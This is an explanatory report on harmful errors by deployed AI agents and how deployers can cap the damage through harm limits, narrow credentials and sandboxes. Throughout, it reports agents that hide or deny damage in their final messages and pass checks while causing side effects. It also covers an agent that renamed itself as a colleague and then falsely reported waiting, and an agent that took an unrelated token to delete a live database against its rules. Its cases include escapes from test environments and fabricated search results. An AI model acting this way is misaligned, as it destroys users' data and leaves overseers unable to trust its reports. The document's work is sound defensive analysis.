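Wang and Alam's catalogue includes 72 incidents that caused real harm. Sixty-two of them had no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. Security researchers who demonstrate attacks on agents are studying a rather different problem, since 88 of the 89 demonstrations in the catalogue had an attacker.

The most common harm was data loss, in 32 of the 72 cases. Data leaks and escapes from test environments followed, with ten cases each. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or amount. In another 21 it did roughly what it was asked but took a drastic step that a human organisation would have required someone to confirm. Only seven agents broke an explicit instruction, so the Replit deletion is a slightly misleading example.

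In a less famous but more typical incident, a user asked an agent to reorganise a folder of documents. Some of the files were only empty placeholders, because their contents were in Apple's cloud storage. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. GPT-5.6-sol did this in all three runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding product, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither product caused harm in nine other replications of destructive actions.

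To find out why agents take such steps, Wang, Alam and colleagues went back to 208 harmful runs and stopped each one just before the first harmful action. They had the same model choose its next action again five times, first with everything unchanged and then with a single edit, such as a warning or a restated rule. In 118 runs, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42 runs, the model acted even with the hazard stated, and nearly all of these involved Gemini or DeepSeek.

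Only 14 of the 208 were rare slips that the same model would usually avoid on another try. A model that goes wrong in a given setting will often go wrong there again, whereas a human driver's mistakes are often momentary lapses. This fits the study's analysis of variance, in which differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%.

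The 2% comes from comparing five models that were all in current use, and the model would probably account for a larger share in a sample with a wider range of ages. On 63 of the replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs (95% interval 9 to 18%), compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Sonnet 5.5 no longer deleted the originals of the cloud placeholders. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on another 30 replications.

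Deployers may not notice the harm when it happens. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. Checking that the task was completed may not reveal the harm either. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 coding tasks, each with one test for the requested result and another for a particular side effect. One task asks for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the text again if the script is run twice. An agent can satisfy this by emptying the second file, which nobody asked it to change. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but completed only 37% without causing the harm. The sample is deliberately unrepresentative, since the researchers kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already done the damage, but the results do show that an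 agent can pass every check on its work while destroying something that no check covers.

### How an early mistake survives

In a long task, the damaging action may come many steps after the original error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

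The same researchers examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions, and looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared after another 67% of the run. About 42% of these first faults were bad decisions made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed.

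In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checker noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still passed the gyms as verified. Agents did respond to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. New plans typically changed the next action but still relied on the same belief.

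That last finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes any run in which an agent caught and fixed its mistake. A language model also did the annotation, with no independent human annotation for comparison. However, human labellers had marked the decisive step in some runs, and in 59% of those where a comparison was possible, the model's choice of the first fault fell within one step of theirs. The study provides a lot of evidence about how false beliefs persist but very little about the damage they do, since 92 of the 95 runs touched no shared or outside system.

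An agent can do further damage when it tries to recover from an error. Agents often send a block of code that makes several changes, and the block may fail after some of them have taken effect. The agent then rewrites the block and runs it again. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined such cases in recorded runs and estimated that 24.6% of the recoveries left lasting harm. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries performed an action twice. The others deleted a user's data or made a wrong new entry, such as an order for the wrong product.

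It would help to know whether the danger grows or shrinks as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple rule in which an agent has the same risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and could reach 99% success only on tasks of under a minute. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that this fall may be an illusion, because if some tasks are harder than others, the average risk will decline with length even when the risk within each task is constant. So a deployer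 has no good reason to relax the limits on an agent just because its first hour went well. These curves measure task failures, most of which presumably harm nobody.

### Why incident catalogues give no failure rate

Nobody outside the companies that run AI agents can calculate how many harmful errors the agents make per action, because outsiders cannot count the actions. The equivalent rate for driving is crashes per mile, which a road authority can calculate.

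*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of public disclosures, of which 92 are safety failures without an attacker. In 336 records a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That share depends on who publishes, so it should not be read as the chance that an incident causes harm. It rises to 31% without the single largest source, an independent security research site, and to 40% without the ten largest. Researchers who find a flaw write it up whether or not it has hurt anyone, while companies rarely announce that a safeguard worked.

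The same bias can make a safeguard look effective. In the registry, 54% of records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for agents that asked for approval. This gap is weak evidence for approval gates because 23 of the 25 records in the approval group came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm at any level of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or the effect of controls.

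Even the mix of harms varies by source. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied problems that users of coding assistants had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Systems crashed or degraded in 75.1% of the safety failures it found, and data loss occurred in 31.1%. In Wang and Alam's catalogue of real harm, data loss was the most common category, at 44%. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the GitHub study drew 547 failures from 16,586 reports. That is 3.3% of complaints, which can't be converted to a failure rate per use because the number of uses without incident is missing. Deployers can still use catalogues to see what can go wrong and check which of those failures their own setup would allow.

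### The arithmetic of rare errors

Without measured rates, a deployer can still work out what an assumed rate would imply. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is an error, and one error in 1,000 does harm. Then:

harmful errors per year = actions per year × errors per action × harmful share of errors

= (50,000 × 365) × (1/10,000) × (1/1,000) ≈ 1.8

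If harmful errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−1.825), or about 84%. So an agent that is right 99.99% of the time would probably do harm within the year.

| Assumption | Harmful errors expected per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 | 84% |
| A model that errs a tenth as often | 0.18 | 17% |
| The better model with ten times the use | 1.8 | 84% |
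| The better model, ten times the use, and a tenth as many errors doing harm | 0.18 | 17% |

The formula has the same form as the one for road deaths. Use corresponds to distance travelled, the model's error rate to crashes per kilometre, and the harmful share of errors to deaths per crash. A better model lowers the error rate. The harmful share depends largely on what the agent can reach, and separating Replit's databases reduced it without changing the model. The formula leaves out the size of each loss, so a duplicate refund and a destroyed archive count equally.

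The weakest assumption in this estimate is that errors are independent. Models tend to repeat an error in the same setting, so harmful errors may well arrive in bursts. If they came in groups of five, the expected number would still be 1.8 a year, but the chance of having any in a given year would fall to 31%. Most years would have none and a bad year would be far worse, so the deployer could learn very little from a quiet first year.

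### The case for improving the model first

Models are becoming less likely to make harmful errors, so a deployer could reasonably ask why it should build all these barriers instead of buying a better model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In a simulated customer service job, the newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions.

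A better model also protects people whose deployer never thought about safety. Lemkin did not know that what he took to be two databases was only one, so he could hardly have asked for a barrier between them. A model that checked before running the tests would still have saved him. This protection is passive for the user, which is the kind Baker and Haddon preferred, and one improvement by a developer reaches every customer who upgrades. The 2% figure is not a good reason to run an agent on a careless model because it is cheap.

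The case is weaker as an argument for waiting. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the same 24 months. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. The study covers only two benchmarks, but developers' reports also describe errors that persist in strong models. Anthropic writes that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internals indicate it is aware of crossing a line.

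Use is also growing. Wang and Alam's catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker from all of 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, while models were getting better. Some of the increase must come from more reporting, but we would also expect an increase if companies gave better models more work and wider access. Wider access makes a larger share of errors harmful, so it can cancel out an improvement in the model even if the number of actions stays the same.

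Some errors also happen because the agent lacks a fact, and better judgement alone won't prevent those. Sonnet 5.5's success with the cloud placeholders suggests that newer models may get better at looking for such facts. Until they do so reliably, often only the deployer knows which database is live and which archive has no second copy. The deployer can't repair its current model, though it can switch to a better one, but it can change an agent's permissions the same day.

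## Setting a harm limit for a deployment

An estimate of two harmful errors a year is of little use to a company until it also knows how much harm one of them could do. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that one error can affect before something outside the agent stops it. A harm limit puts a number on the blast radius so that engineers can design for it. It is the largest loss that the deployer designs the deployment to allow from one error before anyone notices it.

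The running example here is an online shop whose agent answers complaints and issues refunds. The shop and its figures are fictional.

### Listing what the agent can do

The deployer starts by listing every tool the agent has and every credential those tools use. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an agent's blast radius depends on what it is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt does not remove any of those abilities.

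Credentials need their own lines in the inventory because they often allow more actions than the tool that uses them. The shop's refund tool offers only refunds, but the key it uses may also permit transfers to any bank account, and an agent that can run commands might find the key and use it directly. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) compare such dormant permissions to a bank customer's unused credit line. Banks count part of the unused credit as money at risk because customers in financial trouble tend to draw on it.

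Next, the deployer writes down the worst call that the tool would accept for each entry, however foolish it looks. One agent, for example, sent $441,000 to a stranger. The deployer then estimates the loss per action, the number of actions per minute, the minutes until something stops them, and the recoverable share of the loss. The table shows the shop's inventory before it sets any limits, assuming that a fault goes unnoticed for 45 minutes.

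| Tool or credential | Worst plausible call | Loss per action | Actions a minute | Loss in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Refunds an order that nobody returned | Up to $500 | 20 | $450,000 |
| Email tool | Sends one customer's order history to another | One customer's privacy | 20 | 900 customers |
| Address editor | Redirects a parcel | One parcel | 20 | 900 parcels |
| Payments key | Empties the shop's account | The whole balance | One is enough | The whole balance |

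The last row matters most, because a limit on the refund tool protects much less than it appears to if the agent can access that key.

### The loss formula

For each row, the worst-case loss is:

loss = (L × R × T, or C if C is lower) × U

- L is the loss per action, the most that one accepted call can cost, including whatever follows from it.
- R is the rate, the largest number of calls per minute that the system will accept from all copies of the agent together. The usual pace is no guide, because a faulty agent may work much faster.
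- T is the time to stop, from the first wrong action until something outside the agent blocks the next one. It includes the time people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and revoke access.
- C is the total cap, the most that the system will let through before it refuses further actions.
- U is the unrecoverable share, the part of the loss that remains after any recovery.

Running copies of an agent in parallel can raise R quickly. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of model time before anyone noticed, and extrapolates to more than $100 an hour for ten or more parallel agents. When estimating T, the deployer can't rely on the agent to report its own mistake, since agents often leave damage out of their final messages. A fault may also run much longer on a Saturday night than on a Tuesday morning.

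A cap counts as C only if software enforces it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a harness with spending limits fixed before each run, reports a defect in its own software that was undetectable from outside because everything an operator could inspect was correct. It compares this defect with the Replit deletion and with an agent that tried to clear a project's cache and removed an entire drive. In all three cases, nothing enforced the stated rule.

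U is the easiest term to misuse. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recoverable share as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the shop has an 80% chance of catching a wrong refund before the customer spends the money, and then a 50% chance of getting it back, it recovers 40% on average and U is 0.6. But on a bad day the shop may recover nothing. Because the figure after recovery is a forecast, the harm limit should be the figure before recovery, with U set to 1.

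Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, adapt the formula banks use to estimate losses from bad loans. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. A harm limit leaves out the probability because it has to hold even when an unlikely error happens.

Their work also gives a reason to use pessimistic values for all the terms at once. An attack that makes a harmful action more likely may also hide the evidence and widen the agent's access. In their simulation, which uses invented parameters, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the terms' separate averages.

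### Limits for the refund agent

Without limits, the shop's agent could make 900 wrong refunds of $500 each in 45 minutes, costing the shop $450,000. The table adds one limit at a time.

| Limits in force | Loss in 45 minutes | If the shop recovers 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | $270,000 |
| $100 a refund | $90,000 | $54,000 |
| $100 a refund, 5 refunds a minute | $22,500 | $13,500 |
| $100 a refund, 5 refunds a minute, $5,000 a day | $5,000 | $3,000 |

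With all three limits, the agent reaches its daily total after ten minutes and spends nothing more in the other 35. The smaller limits are still useful because without them the agent could spend the whole $5,000 on ten refunds in half a minute, too quickly for anyone to step in.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, also propose a ceiling for each action and another for the total, because an agent could otherwise make any number of refunds that are each small enough to pass. They add that a ceiling still works when the agent is confident and wrong, unlike a safeguard triggered by signs of doubt.

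If the daily total resets at midnight, a fault that begins at 23:50 can use up one day's $5,000 limit by midnight and the next day's by 00:10, for a total of $10,000 within the same 45 minutes. Aldridge and Krawciw avoid this by adding up the actions in a rolling window, and a breach halts the agent until someone has reviewed it. Without the halt, a fault that nobody notices for a week costs $35,000.

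A harm limit can also extend to the helper agents that an agent starts. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives each resource a risk score between 0 and 1, and defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the resources within its permissions whose scores do not exceed its remaining budget. Each helper inherits both the agent's ceiling and the amount already used. If an agent with a ceiling of 0.5 has used 0.3, it and any helper it starts can touch only resources scored at 0.2 or less.

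Muruaga proves that the blast radius can't grow as work passes down such a chain, but the proof covers only a single chain. If the refund agent starts ten helpers in parallel, all ten have to draw on one shared balance. Otherwise, each helper could spend the full budget.

### One fault in many deployments

Suppose 200 shops use the same refund agent, and a model update makes it misread returns policies. All 200 agents may start paying out wrongly on the same morning. If each stops at its $5,000 limit, together they lose $1 million before any money is recovered. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many agents or safeguards fail together.

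Average losses don't reveal the risk of a shared fault. Suppose each of 200 shops has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs it $5,000. The expected total loss is $10,000 a year, whether the faults are independent or shared. But the chance of losing more than $40,000 in a year is below one in a thousand if the faults are independent, whereas if they all come from one shared cause, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

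In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the loss from a shared fault does not average out, however many agents a company runs. Using several AI models helps but may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that defer to one another under stress can fail together even if they run on different models, and shops with different models may still use the same faulty payments software.

So somebody needs to set a limit across all the deployments. A company that owns all 200 shops could halt every agent once their combined refunds pass a set total, higher than that of an ordinary busy day. If the shops have separate owners, none of them can see the combined figure, and only the agent's vendor or the payments company can act on it. Having to compensate every owner for a $5,000 loss could bankrupt the vendor, even if each owner might survive that loss. But with a shared limit, one false alarm stops refunds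 in all 200 shops at once.

### Choosing the tolerable loss

There is no formula for the tolerable loss. The shop's owner could start from the loss that would close the business, say $60,000, and set the limit far below it, because the same fault may recur before anyone understands it and a cap may fail. With a limit of $5,000, the shop would survive several such faults in a year.

The owner then has to compare the limit with ordinary business. If genuine refunds come to $2,000 on a busy day, the agent will rarely reach its cap. If they come to $8,000, it will stop in the middle of the day, and the staff will soon ask for a higher cap. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the aim as the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task. That aim is sensible only if the agent can do the task without risking more than the tolerable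 loss. When it can't, the owner has to give part of the work to people or accept a slower agent.

Which actions a limit removes can matter more than how many. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated a refund agent in five customer service scenarios, counting both refused legitimate requests and wrongly paid refunds as losses. The average loss was $302 with no restrictions and $287 with a fixed cap that left the agent about 75% of its authority. A method that released authority according to the risk of each action reduced the loss to $147 while leaving the agent 77% of its authority, and to $52 while leaving it 63%. The dollar amounts mean little outside the simulation, but a deployer can look through its own list of permissions for those whose removal would cut losses sharply.

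The person who sets a harm limit is often not the one who would bear the loss. Aldridge and Krawciw want someone independent of the team that builds the agent to set and review the ceilings, because they reflect how much risk the institution accepts. An independent reviewer inside the company does not fully protect its customers. Suppose the refund agent gets a sign wrong and charges cards instead of crediting them. With a daily limit of $5,000, it could charge fifty people $100 each, which would annoy them, or charge one person $100 fifty times, and that person may then be unable to pay the rent. The shop needs a second, much lower limit on what the agent can take from any one customer.

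### Harms that money does not measure

The inventory also included lost privacy and lost parcels. Aldridge and Krawciw would score non-monetary actions, such as suspending an account, on a severity scale and count them toward the same ceiling. Nagaraj and Lee object to any common scale. They see no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars, and argue that setting a conversion rate only hides a value judgement in a constant.

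Scores are convenient for ranking risks, but Nagaraj and Lee's argument for setting a separate limit on each type of harm is stronger. Under a single limit, an agent that has issued few refunds can leak more records before it is stopped, which nobody intended. Separate limits prevent this. The shop might allow $5,000 in refunds, five misdirected parcels and one misdirected email before the agent stops. Some harms are intolerable in any amount, so a limit above zero is unsuitable for them.

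A limit in other units can still be precise. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system for agents that repair faults in large web applications, where many small services depend on one another. Before each repair, the system tries it on a simulated copy and looks at every service within three steps of the target:

blast radius = sum over those services of (traffic weight × share of the simulated period during which the service is degraded)

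A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. If a restart degrades one service of weight 0.5 for 40% of the period and another of weight 0.3 for 10% of it, the blast radius is 0.23.

The researchers injected five kinds of fault into a test application, with 100 trials of each. When a model's repairs ran unchecked, they harmed 25.6% of previously healthy services. The full system reduced this to 5.2%, but people had to review 35% of the actions. A stricter threshold reduced the harm further but required people to review up to 80% of the actions, so setting a lower harm limit here means committing more staff time to review.

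### Robots that work beside people

Factory robots that share a workspace with people have a literal limit on physical harm. The current rules are in the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which the international standards body ISO (2025) published in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that set force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The limits are in an advisory annex, but the main text requires the installer to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

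Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed. Part of the limits comes from a study that pressed on 100 healthy adults to find where pain began. The model treats the body as a spring. A robot of effective mass M moving at speed v hits a body part of effective mass m, and the tissue compresses until the two move together. The kinetic energy lost by then has to stay within what the tissue can store at the greatest permitted force F, where k is its stiffness:

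½ × Mm / (M + m) × v² = F² / 2k

A robot may therefore move faster if it is lighter or can only touch a less sensitive part of the body. A limb trapped against a wall or table can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m as infinite, which the standard does not do. For most of the body, the standard also allows only half as much force in a lasting squeeze as in a brief impact. With both adjustments, the formula allows an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg that might trap someone's forearm to move at only about a quarter of the speed it could use if the forearm were free.

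The limit has to be much tighter when the system can't tell how vulnerable the person it might harm is. For one commercial robot arm, the permitted speed averaged 2.2 metres per second for contact with a hand and 0.22 for contact with a face. If the robot can't tell which part of the body it might hit or whether the person can recoil, it has to keep to about 0.10 metres per second everywhere. Likewise, a refund agent that can't tell a customer with $200 in the bank from one with $200,000 needs a charging limit low enough for the customer with $200.

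Two features of the robot rules also suit AI deployments. Under the 2025 edition, an installer can validate an application as safe for work beside people, but not a robot on its own, because even a slow, light arm may be holding something sharp. A harm limit similarly applies to a deployment, and the same model may need a different limit in another shop. Zanella and colleagues also report that limiting total energy is not enough, since a robot that releases a permitted amount too quickly can still move suddenly and dangerously. Researchers have therefore added limits on power, the rate at which the robot delivers energy, just as the shop limits refunds per minute as well as per day.

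### How far the energy comparison goes

A harm limit is like kinetic energy in that the designer fixes it before an error happens, and it stays the same whatever the cause. A car at 30 km/h carries the same energy whether its driver is drunk or blinded by glare. Similarly, the refund agent can lose up to $5,000 whether it misread the policy, repeated a failed batch or followed a fraudster's instructions. The shop doesn't have to predict which of these will happen, as long as the cap works in all of them.

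The analogy with road safety fails first because the harms from an AI deployment have no common unit. A road engineer can compare a lorry with a bicycle because the harm in every crash comes from energy, which is measured in joules. No similar unit exists for comparing losses of money, private records and parcels.

There is also no agreed injury threshold. Road engineers have curves relating speed to injury risk, but they disagree about whether a 10% risk of serious injury corresponds to 30 or 55 km/h. The robot limits are less settled. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes most of them as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature, and cites impact thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder. There is no equivalent curve for agents, and people differ far more in their bank balances than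 in how much force their bodies can bear.

Unlike energy, people also look for gaps in the rules. A customer who discovers that the agent approves refunds below $100 without question will ask for $99, and may tell others. During an attack, the deployer should expect to lose the full amount the cap allows.

The most serious difference is that one effect can trigger others. A crash between two cars can't release much more energy than they brought to it, while a single command can lead to losses far larger than the damage it does directly. Sometimes the chain of effects is short enough to simulate. In Cai and colleagues' pilot study, effects more than three steps away made up less than 2% of the total degradation. But they assume a complete map of which services depend on which, and a company whose systems change every week may not have one. A leaked password is worse because anyone who gets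 it can copy and reuse it, so no upper estimate of the loss per action would be reliable. The deployer should keep such a credential out of the agent's reach rather than guess at the loss.

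## Restricting what an agent can reach, how much and how fast

A deployer can keep a credential away from an agent only if it knows where the credential is and what it permits. Jer Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. He had a token in a file and did not know what it permitted. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used the token to delete the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

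### The PocketOS deletion

Crane gave the first account about 30 hours later, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before they go live, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that the hosting company, Railway, provides for a database. It needed a Railway credential to do that, and it found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

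The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which held the live database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation.

The backups were also lost because, Crane writes, Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while Railway could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover any of the data.

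In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and reports that the company restored all the data. Railway keeps its own disaster recovery copies at another site. The delete command had also made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS's data loss was therefore temporary, but its customers still had serious problems that weekend.

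Crane complains that every Railway token carried full rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process made the widest kind the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limited how much of an account the holder could reach, whereas Crane wanted a token that allowed only one kind of action. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but Crane could not have used it to manage the live domains. A token for the live environment would presumably still have allowed its holder to delete the live database.

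The worst design fault was that the same access could destroy both the data and the backups. Jarmak notes that deleting the backups required no additional permission. Crane calls such a backup "a copy in the same blast radius as the original".

Railway also let anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard undo the deletion within 48 hours, but deletions sent directly to its programming interface (API) had no such delay. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. It also delays the deletion of backups, and it promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. A limit belongs at the resource itself, where it applies to every route, because an agent may well take a route its deployer never thought about.

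### Why an instruction is not a boundary

PocketOS's project rules prohibited guessing, and Cursor's instructions barred the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it after the event. But it suggests that the rules were in the agent's context and did not prevent the deletion.

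An instruction in a prompt changes how likely a model's outputs are, but it doesn't make any output impossible. Railway's server received only the command and the token, so it could not have applied PocketOS's rules. With permissions, the server checks each request against a list of rights and refuses anything not on the list, whatever text led the model to send it.

Instructions still help. Jarmak points out that better prompting produces fewer bad proposals and so less unnecessary review. In the replayed incidents described earlier, a warning, a restated rule or a similar edit often cut the harm by half or more. A deployer should write the instruction, then work out the harm limit as if the agent might ignore it.

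### Separate identities and narrow credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. For an agent, the first step is its own identity, meaning an account with its own rights and log entries. An agent that uses an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and nobody can easily tell which of them did what or block the agent without also blocking the employee. Microsoft advises giving each agent's identity a named owner and a written purpose.

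Jarmak would make that identity read-only by default. An agent diagnosing a failed software release, for example, can read the configuration, the logs and the version number of the running program, but not change them. If it concludes that the company should go back to the previous version, it submits a request naming the service, the version and the expected effect. Once a person or a separate program approves, the agent receives a token that works only for that operation and then expires, so anyone who finds it in a file a month later can't use it. The PocketOS token, by contrast, was long-lived and gave access to the whole account.

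Railway now points customers to a connection for AI tools that issues short-lived tokens and offers only a fixed set of commands. Abdelwahab's claim that with this connection "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" goes too far, because an agent can still use a permitted command on the wrong database.

Narrow credentials take work to set up and maintain, because somebody has to define a role for each task and handle every request for more access. Access also tends to widen. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access, later wants it to repair the problems it finds, and grants broad write access because that is quicker than designing a new role. Administrators hand out temporary access and forget to set an expiry date. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. An agent that can read private files and write in a public ticketing system can publish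 a private file, even if nobody meant to allow that.

An agent may also get around a limit indirectly. An agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to edit the policy that controls who can, take on an administrator's role, or use a helper program with wider rights to delete it. Jarmak recommends tracing every such path and giving the agent no credential that can delete backups, alter them or shorten how long the company keeps them. The agent can still use a read-only page to check that last night's backup succeeded.

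When a platform offers only broad credentials, a deployer can put a small service of its own between the agent and the platform. For PocketOS, this service would hold the broad token and accept only requests to add or remove a domain, so the agent could not use the token for anything else. The arrangement fails if someone leaves another copy of the token where the agent can read it.

### Separate systems, sandboxes and networks

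PocketOS had separate staging and live environments, but one token gave access to both. Replit's preview app had the same weakness because it shared the live database. Separation therefore has to cover credentials and data as well as names. Abdelwahab notes that a person knows the difference between "production" and "staging" even when the API treats them the same, but an agent often does not.

Test data can also end up in live systems. In October 2011, the US stockbroker Knight Capital ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), one of Knight's trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Separate environments cost money because the company has to pay for a second system and keep it realistic. If the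 test copy becomes outdated, changes that worked in testing may fail on the live system, and developers will be tempted to test on the live system instead.

A sandbox confines the agent on the computer where it runs. The operating system lets the agent's programs use certain files and connections and blocks access to anything else. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, the agent's files belonged to a different user account, so the operating system blocked every attempt to change them. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting such limits, starting with the program and its files, followed by the network, the rate of requests and the budget.

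A good sandbox can also save time. Huang and Zhou give the example of Codex CLI, which can run in a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do. People then have fewer actions to approve, which may make them more careful with the rest.

Network restrictions work best when they block everything by default and the deployer lists the addresses the agent needs. An agent that falls for a prompt injection then has fewer places to send stolen data. But allowing an address can permit more than the deployer intends. Railway's API could reach both staging and live volumes, so a rule that let the agent work on staging volumes would also have let it reach live ones. Similarly, an agent allowed to download a library from a code-sharing site may also be able to publish files there.

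Sandboxes often have gaps that their owners made for convenience, such as a shared folder that happens to contain a password. A sandbox also doesn't protect anything inside it, or any outside systems that the agent can access with the credentials it holds. The main drawback is that a sandbox blocks ordinary work, such as downloading a package or reading an online manual, and an impatient user may turn it off.

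### Access that is too narrow

Restricting an agent's access can also cause errors. Jarmak cites a practitioner who reviewed a year of internal agent deployments and found that agents with overly narrow permissions made decisions without seeing the whole situation, while broad permissions let small mistakes do a lot of damage. This single account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The mechanism is plausible, though. For example, a refund agent that can read a customer's complaint but not the delivery record may refund a parcel that arrived last week.

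Jarmak proposes setting read and write permissions separately, with broad read access and tightly restricted write access. This seems right for logs and delivery records, but it is riskier for medical files or payroll, because anything the agent can read may appear in something it writes.

An agent that lacks access may look for it elsewhere. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch, and the agent responded by finding another credential. A deployer that narrows an agent's rights should therefore also remove stray credentials and give the agent a simple way to report that it is stuck.

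### The wallet transfer and caps on amounts

Access restrictions can't block the actions an agent needs for its job. A refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so the deployer has to limit how much it pays.

The case of Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent, shows what can happen without such a limit. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, describes giving the agent a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and permission to amuse itself. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this currency and sending it to people who begged online.

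In February 2026, the agent's session crashed because of an overlong tool name, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old logs and picked up the habit again, but it had never recorded that it already owned a large number of tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 for an uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them all to the stranger. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000 and points to the risk of irreversible payments.

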